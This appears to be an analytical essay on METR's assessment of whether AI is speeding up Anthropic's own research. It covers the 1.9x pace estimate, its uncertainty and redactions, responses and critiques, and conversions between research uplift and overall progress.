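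METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion. News coverage tended to drop these qualifications. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

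The main public evidence is the 1.9x figure from Anthropic's capability index. Its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to turn test results into an index.

Those assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit, so its scale depends partly on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed. Recent gains are larger than they look if the gaps between hard tasks are wider than assumed, and smaller if the gaps are narrower. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, and Brinsa notes that METR found most of them fitted the data about equally well.

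Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate, but the public data don't show which is right.

Data from unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz considers it valid to read the public data as a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but not once the newer internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9x, from about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, since a model can speed up research long before its public release.

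METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is the least certain part of the assessment. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

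A pace of 1.9x and a share of 80% give the progress multiplier of about 1.7x mentioned earlier (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Other combinations give quite different multipliers.

| Pace compared with before | AI caused half of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| 2.9x | 1.95x | 2.5x | 2.9x |

The central figure is compatible with Anthropic's August statement, since both put AI's own contribution below 2x. But Anthropic could still have crossed its threshold, which applies to the total acceleration.

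METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to the conversion exponent because a severe chip shortage would be such a bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted the details.

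The redactions are the assessment's main weakness. Anthropic said the evidence it removed could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and important intermediate measures. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about what it means.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, so outsiders have a reason to want more than one evaluator.

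### Replies to the assessment

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, and wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In April, the company had still placed itself well short of a doubling.

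The most detailed public criticism is *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's graph in several ways. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope. A jump at Mythos followed by a moderately faster slope also fits the data well. In that fit, the new slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new trend starts ten weeks after Mythos became available inside the company. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the progress multiplier would be about 1.5x.

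It makes sense to allow for a delay before a new model speeds up AI progress. Researchers need time to learn how to use it, and their improvements then take months to show up in a finished model. The new model therefore can't have caused gains that appear the week it arrives.

The trend also depends on which family of models goes into the graph. Among Anthropic's Opus models, scores have recently risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Opus models have been catching up, perhaps by learning from Mythos's output. If so, some of the recent rise would be temporary.

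dprkay's objections still leave a substantial acceleration. dprkay's own best guess is that the pace is now about 2x, but was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026.

Hiring is a more direct alternative explanation to AI, but it probably can't explain most of the increase. Anthropic was already growing before October 2025, so only faster growth could raise the pace. Suppose its research staff used to grow 1.5-fold a year and then doubled in one year, making it 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Even if adding researchers helped as much as speeding up existing ones by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponent implies that software progress would be 1.17 times as fast and overall progress about 1.11 times as fast. A few exceptional hires could have an outsized effect, however.

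The assessment surprised several forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also calculate an AI contribution of 1.7x from METR's figures. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. The result could mean that progress is faster than they thought, their model was poor, or the estimate is too high. They mostly drew the first conclusion and moved their forecasts earlier.

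### From the pace of progress back to uplift

The conversion formula can also be used in reverse, to find the uplift needed for a given speedup in progress. Cotra reasons that if AI doubles overall progress, software progress must more than double, since training runs don't grow any faster. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x for software. If researchers and chips are equally important, the exponent is one half, so the uplift must be the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x.

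Sustaining the faster pace takes more than reaching it, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose each doubling in software quality takes twice as much research as the last, and research effort normally doubles every year. Software quality then also doubles every year. For quality to double twice a year, research effort has to quadruple every year. If hiring and new chips still only double research effort each year, AI's contribution must also double every year. Anthropic has been moving faster for several months, so Cotra raises the estimate of today's uplift to perhaps 10x, but stresses the uncertainty.

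This is close to the 12x from the staff polls, as Cotra notes, but the agreement is weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on the exponent. If software progress is 2.5x, the uplift needed at the start is 6x with an exponent of 0.5, but 21x with 0.3 and under 4x with 0.7. The figure also depends on attributing the whole doubling to AI. With METR's 1.7x instead, software progress is about 2.05x, and squaring that gives an uplift of 4.2x.

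We can't yet estimate the exponent from the data without knowing how accurately people report their own productivity. If the progress multiplier is 1.7x and staff really are 12 times as productive, the exponent is log 2.05 ÷ log 12, or about 0.29, close to Anthropic's low estimate from April. If they are actually four times as productive, the exponent is about 0.52, close to Greenblatt's. The pace of progress would be the same whether staff judge their speed accurately and the chip shortage is severe, or they overestimate their speed threefold and the shortage is milder.

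Anthropic could test which of these cases holds by randomly choosing some of its research teams and doubling their computing power for experiments for a few months. If the exponent for researchers is 0.52, the exponent for computing power is 0.48, and those teams should progress 1.4 times as fast as the others. If the exponent for researchers is 0.29, they should progress 1.6 times as fast. Because the difference is small and a team's progress is hard to measure, the company would need many teams or several repetitions of the experiment.
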